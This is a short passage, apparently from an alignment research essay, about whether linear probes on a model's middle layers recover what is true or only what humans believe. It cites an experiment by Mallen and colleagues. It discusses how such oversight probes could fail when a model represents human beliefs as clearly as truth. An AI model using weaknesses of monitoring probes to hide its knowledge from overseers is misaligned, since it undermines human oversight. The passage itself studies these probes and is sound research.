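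A method biased towards some ways of computing the answer does not meet that last condition. The linear probes that Mallen and colleagues fitted to middle layers may be an example, since they were trained on easy questions and their outputs still mostly matched the truth on hard ones. But the alternative to the truth in that experiment was Bob's simple rule, and there were no questions that the human labellers would have misjudged. A model trained on human writing may represent what people believe at least as clearly as what is true, and nothing would then bias a linear probe towards the truth.
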